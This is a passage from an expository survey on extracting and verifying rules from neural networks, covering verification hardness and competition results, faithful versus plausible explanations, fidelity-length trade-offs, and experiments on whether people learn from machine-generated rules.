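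"Co-NP-complete" means that the question is as hard as proving that no choice of true and false satisfies a 3-SAT formula. Wurm shows this by turning any such formula into a network whose output can reach 1 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. Anyone who finds an input that breaks a rule can quickly prove it by running the network on that input. But nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every true rule, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

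Wurm also proved that rules of the first three kinds can't completely describe a ReLU network with a numerical output unless that output is constant. Such a rule can only limit the output to a fixed set of values, for example between 2 and 3, and a slightly different network could stay within the same limits. Rules can still determine which class a network chooses, as DeepRED's 128 rules did. And because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, rules whose conclusions mention the input, such as "the output is 2x + 1", can describe it exactly, though there may be far too many rules to read.

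### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Hardness in the worst case doesn't make every practical case hard. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task gave a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and the tool had to prove the claim or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. These are some of the winner's results:

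| Networks | Solved |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons and 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Formulas of up to 100 variables turned into networks | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classifiers with 30 inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights | 18 of 18 |
| Image networks trained to resist small changes, difficult cases | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers with about 70,000 weights | 123 of 200 |

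The last two scores understate what the tools can do, because the organisers of those tasks chose difficult cases or removed easy ones. The VGG16 score could easily make the tools seem more capable than they are. Each task was to determine whether slightly changing the pixels of a particular photo could change its label, and some tasks allowed only one pixel to change. Proving 18 such claims is much less than proving a general rule about photos.

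One set of tasks came close to checking an extracted description. Researchers had used a set of linear formulas, each for a different region, to approximate a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The tools had to check 60 claims that the network's output stayed within a stated margin of a formula. Nine tools settled all 60 claims, one of which was false.

Searching for a counterexample is usually more effective than sampling at random, but it can also miss counterexamples. Another set of tasks contained counterexamples designed to escape the standard search, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the claim. The winner found 45 of them, while a simple tool that relied on that search found none.

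Verifiers make mistakes as well. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. It counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, far more than any other tool, but the competition penalised it for ten answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

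Proving that a description matches a language model is rarely possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, so a proof needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved claims about what the first two attention layers of GPT-2 do, but only for inputs close to a handful of samples. In the competition, the proofs about sentence classifiers covered only the small classifier, not the language model that computed its numerical inputs.

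A verifier can't check a rule that uses a named concept until somebody defines the concept exactly. It can check "a bedroom if filter 12 is above 5", but to check "a bedroom if the photo shows a bed", it would need a definition of which arrays of pixels show a bed.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose someone describes the COVID-19 networks with the rule "infected if the lungs show cloudy patches". If patches and laterality markers always occurred together in the test images, the rule would give the same answers as a network that used only the markers, and doctors would probably believe it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation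 that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

Testing on data from a different source can reveal the problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified part of each model, as researchers do to understand how a model works. A version that kept only four dimensions of the numbers that control attention matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns of brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still closed the brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

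Another simplification, which made the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting. A description can therefore misrepresent a model by being better at the task, which helps someone who wants to learn the task but misleads someone who has to predict the model. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between simplified and original models when they tested models trained on Java code on other programming languages, especially where the model had to follow a precise procedure.

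Altered inputs test a description better because an experimenter can separate two things that normally occur together. If the patches rule is right, swapping the markers should leave the diagnosis unchanged, and painting out the patches should change it. *Foundational Challenges* calls the general standard counterfactual simulatability, meaning that someone who knows the explanation and the change should be able to predict how the model will respond. Experimenters can also change the model's activations, which is the only way to test claims about its internal steps. Even then, several explanations may pass.

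People should write these predictions down before they run the test. Otherwise, someone who sees the diagnosis change after a marker swap can decide that the swap also blurred the lungs, and keep the rule. Wrong descriptions can also survive when researchers try many of them. If each of 100 wrong descriptions has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five will pass, and a researcher who reports only those will seem to have good evidence. A fresh test with predictions fixed in advance would eliminate most of them. *Position* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study training, and that researchers should treat explanations as scientific hypotheses that predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change this.

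### Length and fidelity

Longer descriptions can usually match a model more closely, but they are harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade as a single quantity to minimise, which adds a description's errors to its size multiplied by a number λ. With invented figures, and size measured in rules, the calculation might look like this:

| Rules | Fidelity | Disagreement + 0.1 × rules | Disagreement + 0.01 × rules |
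|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 18.3 | 18.03 |
| 10 | 91% | **10.0** | 9.1 |
| 14 | 90% | 11.4 | 10.14 |
| 60 | 94% | 12.0 | **6.6** |
| 400 | 95% | 45.0 | 9.0 |

Someone who will read an extra rule only if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of disagreement should choose the ten rules, and someone who will read one for 0.01 points should choose the 60. Nobody should choose the 14, because the ten are shorter and more faithful. The other four options are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative in the table is better in one respect without being worse in the other. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends examining such a range of options, which lets each reader choose, instead of fixing one weight in advance.

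A graph of fidelity against length shows readers the options, provided every point is measured on inputs the description wasn't fitted to. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws such curves for three methods, but measures the new method on the cases it was fitted to and the other two on fresh cases. The paper discloses this, but the mismatch makes the new method's lead hard to interpret. The curves also show that allowing a longer description doesn't always help, because some methods reach their highest fidelity early and then get slightly worse.

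The number of rules is only a rough measure of difficulty, so it helps to report the number and kind of conditions as well.

A model may have no description that is both short and faithful enough. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) counts a set of logical rules as an explanation only if its error and its complexity are both below chosen limits on a stated region of inputs. If no set of rules qualifies, people can relax a limit or explain a smaller region. If they choose a smaller region, they should state which inputs it includes and how much of the data it covers, because ten rules that work for 30% of patients are useful only to someone who can tell which patients those are.

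A good report on the ten rules in the table might read: "Ten rules with 24 conditions agreed with the model on 2,730 of 3,000 new patients from the same hospital (91%, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 92%). Labeling every patient healthy would have matched the model on 70%. Among the 100 patients under 18, the rules agreed with the model on only 60%. We used a verifier to prove that rule 3 matches the model for every patient within the stated ranges. We have not tested the rules at other hospitals."

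## Testing whether people can use what was extracted

Ten rules that agree with a model on 91% of patients are no help to a doctor who can't remember them or applies them wrongly. To find out whether extracted knowledge is usable, researchers have to test it on people. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's ultra-strong standard into a formula:

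```
explanatory effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation
                     − average score after studying only the examples
```

People are scored on new cases. If those who studied extracted rules diagnose 70% of new patients correctly, and those who studied only patients' records diagnose 62%, the explanatory effect is 8 percentage points. A negative effect means people would have done better without the explanation.

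The formula needs two groups, because people who took the test twice would have had practice the second time. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, so that the most able people don't end up in the same group, and give both groups the same examples. As in the comprehensibility test, participants also put the explanation away before answering, because otherwise their scores may only reflect how well they follow written instructions.

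### Naming a relation

Muggleton and colleagues ran two experiments with cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. In the first, 78 students studied programs for four family relations. Some saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw the meaningless labels q1 and q2. For each program, they answered seven questions, such as whether the relation held between two particular people, and wrote down what they thought the relation was. These are the average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets:

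| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Wrong names were often too narrow or too broad. For example, a student who thinks the rules for "ancestor" mean "related" will wrongly accept a pair of cousins.

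Students who are good at logic would probably do well at both naming the relation and answering the questions, so a link between the two doesn't show that finding the right name makes a rule easier to use. As a better test, Muggleton and colleagues had some students in the same experiment name the relation before answering the questions and others afterwards. Naming it first didn't generally raise scores.

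The evidence for using familiar words in the rules is somewhat better. Students who saw "father" and "mother" scored higher on all four relations, although the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". Adding a predicate for "parent of" didn't help in general, even though it cut the longest program from eight rules to three. Shortening a rule set with a new predicate may therefore help readers less than expected, especially if the predicate has no name they recognise.

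### Four rules for an invented chemistry

The second experiment tested whether students did better with a machine's rules than with the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Forty-three students saw which substances two reactions, q1 and q2, turned into which others, along with five pairs of substances labelled "exothermic" and five labelled "not exothermic". From this information, an ILP system called Metagol had learned four rules:

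```
exothermic(X,Y) if q1(X,Z) and q1(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q1(X,Z) and q2(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q2(X,Z) and q2(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q2(X,Z) and q1(Z,Y)
```

For example, q2 turns substance ac into ag, and q1 turns ag into an, so the pair (ac, an) is exothermic by the last rule. Together the rules mean "two reactions lead from X to Y", but the students had to notice that themselves.

Half the students, chosen at random, first tried to work out the rules from the data. Thirteen of these 22 wrote down an answer, and only one was right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. They then saw Metagol's rules, took a comparable test and averaged 5.24. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task instead of looking for the rules, then saw Metagol's rules and averaged 4.33.

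The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 overstates the effect of the rules, because those students had already spent time on the problem and taken a similar test. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect from practice. It is fairer to compare 4.33 with the first group's average before it saw the rules. That average should include the student who found the rules unaided and got full marks, which raises it to 2.00. The explanatory effect is then 2.33 points out of 7, or 33 percentage points.

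This is a large effect for such a short lesson, though some of it may come from students becoming more willing to answer. Five questions offered "true", "false" and "don't know", and the other two offered four answers plus "don't know". Someone who always guessed would average 5 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 3 points. The students without rules scored below that, so many must have chosen "don't know" or consistently applied a wrong rule. The students with rules scored only 1.33 points above that average.

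Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The demonstration is real, but the conditions were favourable. The rules were exactly right, the data contained no errors, and the students already knew the programming language the rules were written in.

### When rules help and when they harm

Ai and colleagues moved from classifying things to choosing actions. They first tried to teach tic-tac-toe to British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly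 to the lines in tic-tac-toe, but few people notice.

An ILP system learned rules for positions that the first player could win in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a player has two marks in a line and the third place is empty. Participants answered 15 test questions, practised on other positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone found out whether their practice moves were right, but only one group saw explanations based on the rules, which used text and pictures to compare the right move with the wrong one.

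The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose first test scores were near the average. The table gives the effect of the explanations on them and its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The last two columns cover a separate group of 30 people, who had to explain some of their moves in writing, and show how many of those moves were correct. The researchers mostly chose wrong or hesitant moves for them to explain, so these figures understate how well the group played.

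| Moves needed to win | Learned rule | Effect on scores | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Make the winning move | none found | 16 of 28 | 12 of 24 |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | better (p = 0.028) | 14 of 33 | 19 of 37 |
| Three | Make one pair, so that you can win in two once the opponent blocks it | worse (p = 0.005) | 15 of 29 | 14 of 29 |

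The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Only the harm has a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which is a common threshold when testing three kinds of position. A second sample, of students, was too small to draw conclusions from, because only two of the nine students analysed had studied without explanations.

The idea of counting pairs also came from people. Ai and colleagues gave it to the learning system as background knowledge and taught it to both groups of participants. The system itself learned which numbers of pairs lead to a win.

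### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", two conditions that a set of rules must meet before it can help people. The first limits how many possible programs a learner would have to search through to find the right one. Their ILP system builds each rule by choosing a template and filling it with predicates. With m templates, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, there are m × p^(1+j) ways to write one rule, because the conclusion and each condition need a predicate. If a group of people can grasp at most n rules, the limit for that group is:

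```
B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

The system had four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, so each rule had 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities. From participants' written explanations, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could cope with two rules and the students with four, which put their limits at 32² = 1,024 and 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possibilities. The strategy for winning in two moves takes two rules, which is just within the workers' limit. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which give about 34 billion possibilities and exceed both groups' limits. People who try to learn it may remember only part of it and play worse than if they had relied on their own judgement. No participant in any group described this strategy well.

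This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because the estimates of two and four came from the same participants whose scores it is supposed to explain. Since only n varied, the formula also adds little to the simpler claim that people struggle with more than two or four of these rules.

The second condition concerns the effort of applying a rule. A rule can help only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. To estimate this work, Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person would have to keep in mind. Each name or variable counts as one, so a tic-tac-toe board costs 10, one for the board itself and nine for its squares. Their example is this board, with X to move:

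```
X  X  O
.  X  .
O  .  O
```

Finding a move involves three entries:

```
move(board, unknown result)      1 + 10 + 1  = 12
move(board, board after move)    1 + 10 + 10 = 21
true                                            1
total                                          34
```

In the example, X takes the middle square of the bottom row, which also wins the game.

For positions that need one move to win, the learned rule is the same as the basic solution, which is to try moves and see whether one wins. Using the rule takes just as much work, so the theory predicts no benefit, and Ai and colleagues found none. For positions that need two moves, a player who knows the rule only has to count pairs instead of considering every reply the opponent could make.

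That comparison may make the rule look better than it is. The calculation treats counting pairs as a single step and, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the work needed to count them. A person has to check up to eight lines, which is harder in the Island Game because the lines aren't straight.

Pilot studies for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) show how hard it can be to find a task of the right difficulty. The researchers wanted to teach people an AI-discovered strategy of accepting losses for later gains. In one pilot, displaying the written strategy more prominently didn't significantly improve learning. After the researchers simplified the task, most people learned the strategy, but in parallel pilots some people discovered it on their own. When the researchers made the task harder again, three of ten participants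 understood the strategy but struggled to carry it out.

### The order of teaching

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, teaching a long procedure in parts may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Online workers arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a virtual balance that compared two at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned.

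The researchers analysed 79 of their 124 participants, again leaving out people with unusually high or low scores on a preliminary test. They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. For example, the answer 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.657 out of 1. People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either skill.

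The benefit of learning merging first may be partly due to timing. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had spent time on merging in between. Ai and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out such effects. A group that practised sorting twice, with an unrelated task in between, would have helped to separate the effect of learning merging from that of recent practice.

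The cognitive window had correctly predicted that the explanations wouldn't improve merging. Just starting to merge two lists of one number each scores 60 on its measure of mental effort, and the learned rules offered no shortcut. But with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so finding no effect is weak support for the theory.

The explanations may have influenced how people sorted. Among the 20 participants who learned merging first and saw explanations, seven used a method resembling quicksort at least once in practice, and 13 did so in the test. Quicksort is an efficient method that nobody had taught them. Answers using this method averaged 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the group's other answers. However, the researchers compared people's choices with 24 sorting programs and then focused on the method whose use had grown most in each group.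 To test whether explanations cause this change, researchers would need to predict it before running a new experiment.

### Explanations written by language models

In these earlier trials, people wrote or adjusted the templates that turned rules into English. A 2025 trial by Muggleton and colleagues used language models for this instead. An ILP system learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults in half as evenly as possible, because either result then rules out about half of them.

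The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would provide. If a test splits the possible faults into shares p and 1 − p, the information in bits is:

```
−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)
```

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. For each question, the best available test earned one point and a test that gave no information earned none.

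Two models interpreted the learned programs, and a third combined their interpretations into an explanation. Three models then graded the results. In separate comparisons, these AI judges preferred the new system's explanations to the handmade templates from the Island Game and sorting studies. The researchers still had to check the highest-rated explanations, and for one lesson they rejected several that did not account for the circuit's structure.

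Of the 144 participants analysed, 40 studied alone, 62 saw the models' explanations and 42 saw short ones written by experts. All practised on circuits and then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups didn't differ significantly on any of these tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

Expert-written explanations seemed to help only in certain subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first test question, those who had read the expert-written explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had studied alone (p = 0.046). The models' explanations gave this subgroup no advantage. The researchers found further differences after also dividing people by reading time and, in one case, keeping only difficult questions. Splitting the data like this produces some apparent effects by chance,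 and a single question is a poor measure of ability.

The main result doesn't rule out a modest benefit either. If the models' explanations really raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a simple comparison of 62 people with 40 would miss the difference about two times in three.

The models in the trial were StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They are far behind those of late 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of how well current models can teach. The disagreement between judges and learners will probably persist with newer models. The judges' criteria included depth, creativity and level of detail, which tend to favour longer explanations, while the expert-written ones kept to the main decision rule. A stronger model could write a short explanation if asked, but AI judges choosing between its drafts by the same criteria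 might still pick the long one.

AI may be more useful as a stand-in for learners than as a judge. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026) revisits an experiment in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. People who were shown which changes would have flipped each prediction later got 63.6% right, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The three kinds of lesson ranked in the same order for eight AI models that learned from a similar artificial dataset. This is encouraging, but three conditions have only six possible orders, so each model had a one-in-six chance of matching by luck, and models trained on similar text may all match by the same luck.

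### Relying on wrong explanations

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images with help from an AI. Explanations considerably improved their performance while they worked with the AI, but had no notable benefit for their lasting knowledge. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. A trial that tests people only while they can see the explanation could miss both problems.

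Mistakes in an explanation can affect people even after they stop seeing it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong explanations. In one, people identified birds less accurately, and non-experts were affected most. In another, people who had worked with wrong explanations of architectural styles also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own. These explanations were plainly wrong, whereas an extracted description is more likely to be slightly wrong.

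Baer and colleagues therefore varied the degree of error. Their 200 participants saw line charts, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined whether an AI labelled the chart A or B. Depending on the group, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that actually determined the label. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's label each time, and then predicted its labels for 20 more.

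People shown highlighting with 70% or 55% fidelity predicted the AI's output less accurately than people shown highlighting with 100% fidelity, but the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Errors in the highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern at all, and even with perfect highlighting only some participants did much better than chance. These results suggest that a small loss of fidelity may do readers little harm, but the study doesn't show where the threshold lies, and highlighted charts are quite different from written rules.

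Some participants correctly predicted what the AI would do but misidentified the pattern it used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was completely correct. So when an explanation is flawed, people can't tell whether it has taught them anything by how well they think they understand.

Feedback on the right answers might help people use a model's explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI. When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together tended to outperform either one alone. When people received explanations without feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of them alone. The experiments differed in other ways too, so feedback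 may not be the cause. If it is, a doctor who learns rules from a model should also find out what happened to the patients.

Even a correct explanation is useless if it tells people only what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much useful information explanations add to what people already use. In a task of judging whether reviews were positive or negative, most of the explanations added almost no such information, so they had little chance of improving decisions. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested a related approach, contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, and found that this can improve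 people's own skills.

### Knowledge from opaque models

The four trials of ultra-strong learning all used rules from ILP systems, not rules extracted from an opaque network. The ILP rules were also correct for simple tasks with clean data, whereas extracted rules usually misrepresent the model in some cases. The trials therefore show that people can sometimes learn from a machine's rules, but not that they can learn from extracted ones.

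Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, came closer. They started with strategies that a computer had learned by trial and error, in a form that people couldn't read. The strategies were for deciding which information to look up before making a plan, and when to stop looking. Someone planning a road trip, for instance, can't research every possible stop. Their program, AI-Interpret, translates such a strategy in three steps:

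1. It records many decisions made by the strategy and groups similar ones together.
2. It looks for the largest set of groups that a simple logical rule can describe accurately, provided that the rule also performs well. It leaves out the other groups.
3. It turns the rule into a flowchart.

The flowcharts significantly improved people's planning in three experiments with different kinds of problem. In a fourth, they worked better than training that gave people feedback and showed them the right decision after each mistake. This is good evidence that people can use knowledge extracted from an opaque model. AI-Interpret's rules are deliberately less faithful to the model so that people can follow them, and the experiments suggest that this was worthwhile. But the researchers designed the flowcharts to be followed step by step, so the improvement doesn't show how much people would remember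 without them.

People have learned from neural networks in board games. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts improved, but they learned from examples, and the study had no control group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. The players could study the programs' moves, so they didn't need extracted rules. Their improvement over several years could also have had other causes, such as better training software.

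A trial of rules extracted from a network would need a third group, which studies equally short rules learned directly from the data. Suppose people average 60% after studying examples, 70% with rules learned from the data and 72% with rules extracted from the network. The extracted rules then have an explanatory effect of 12 percentage points, but only two come from using the network.
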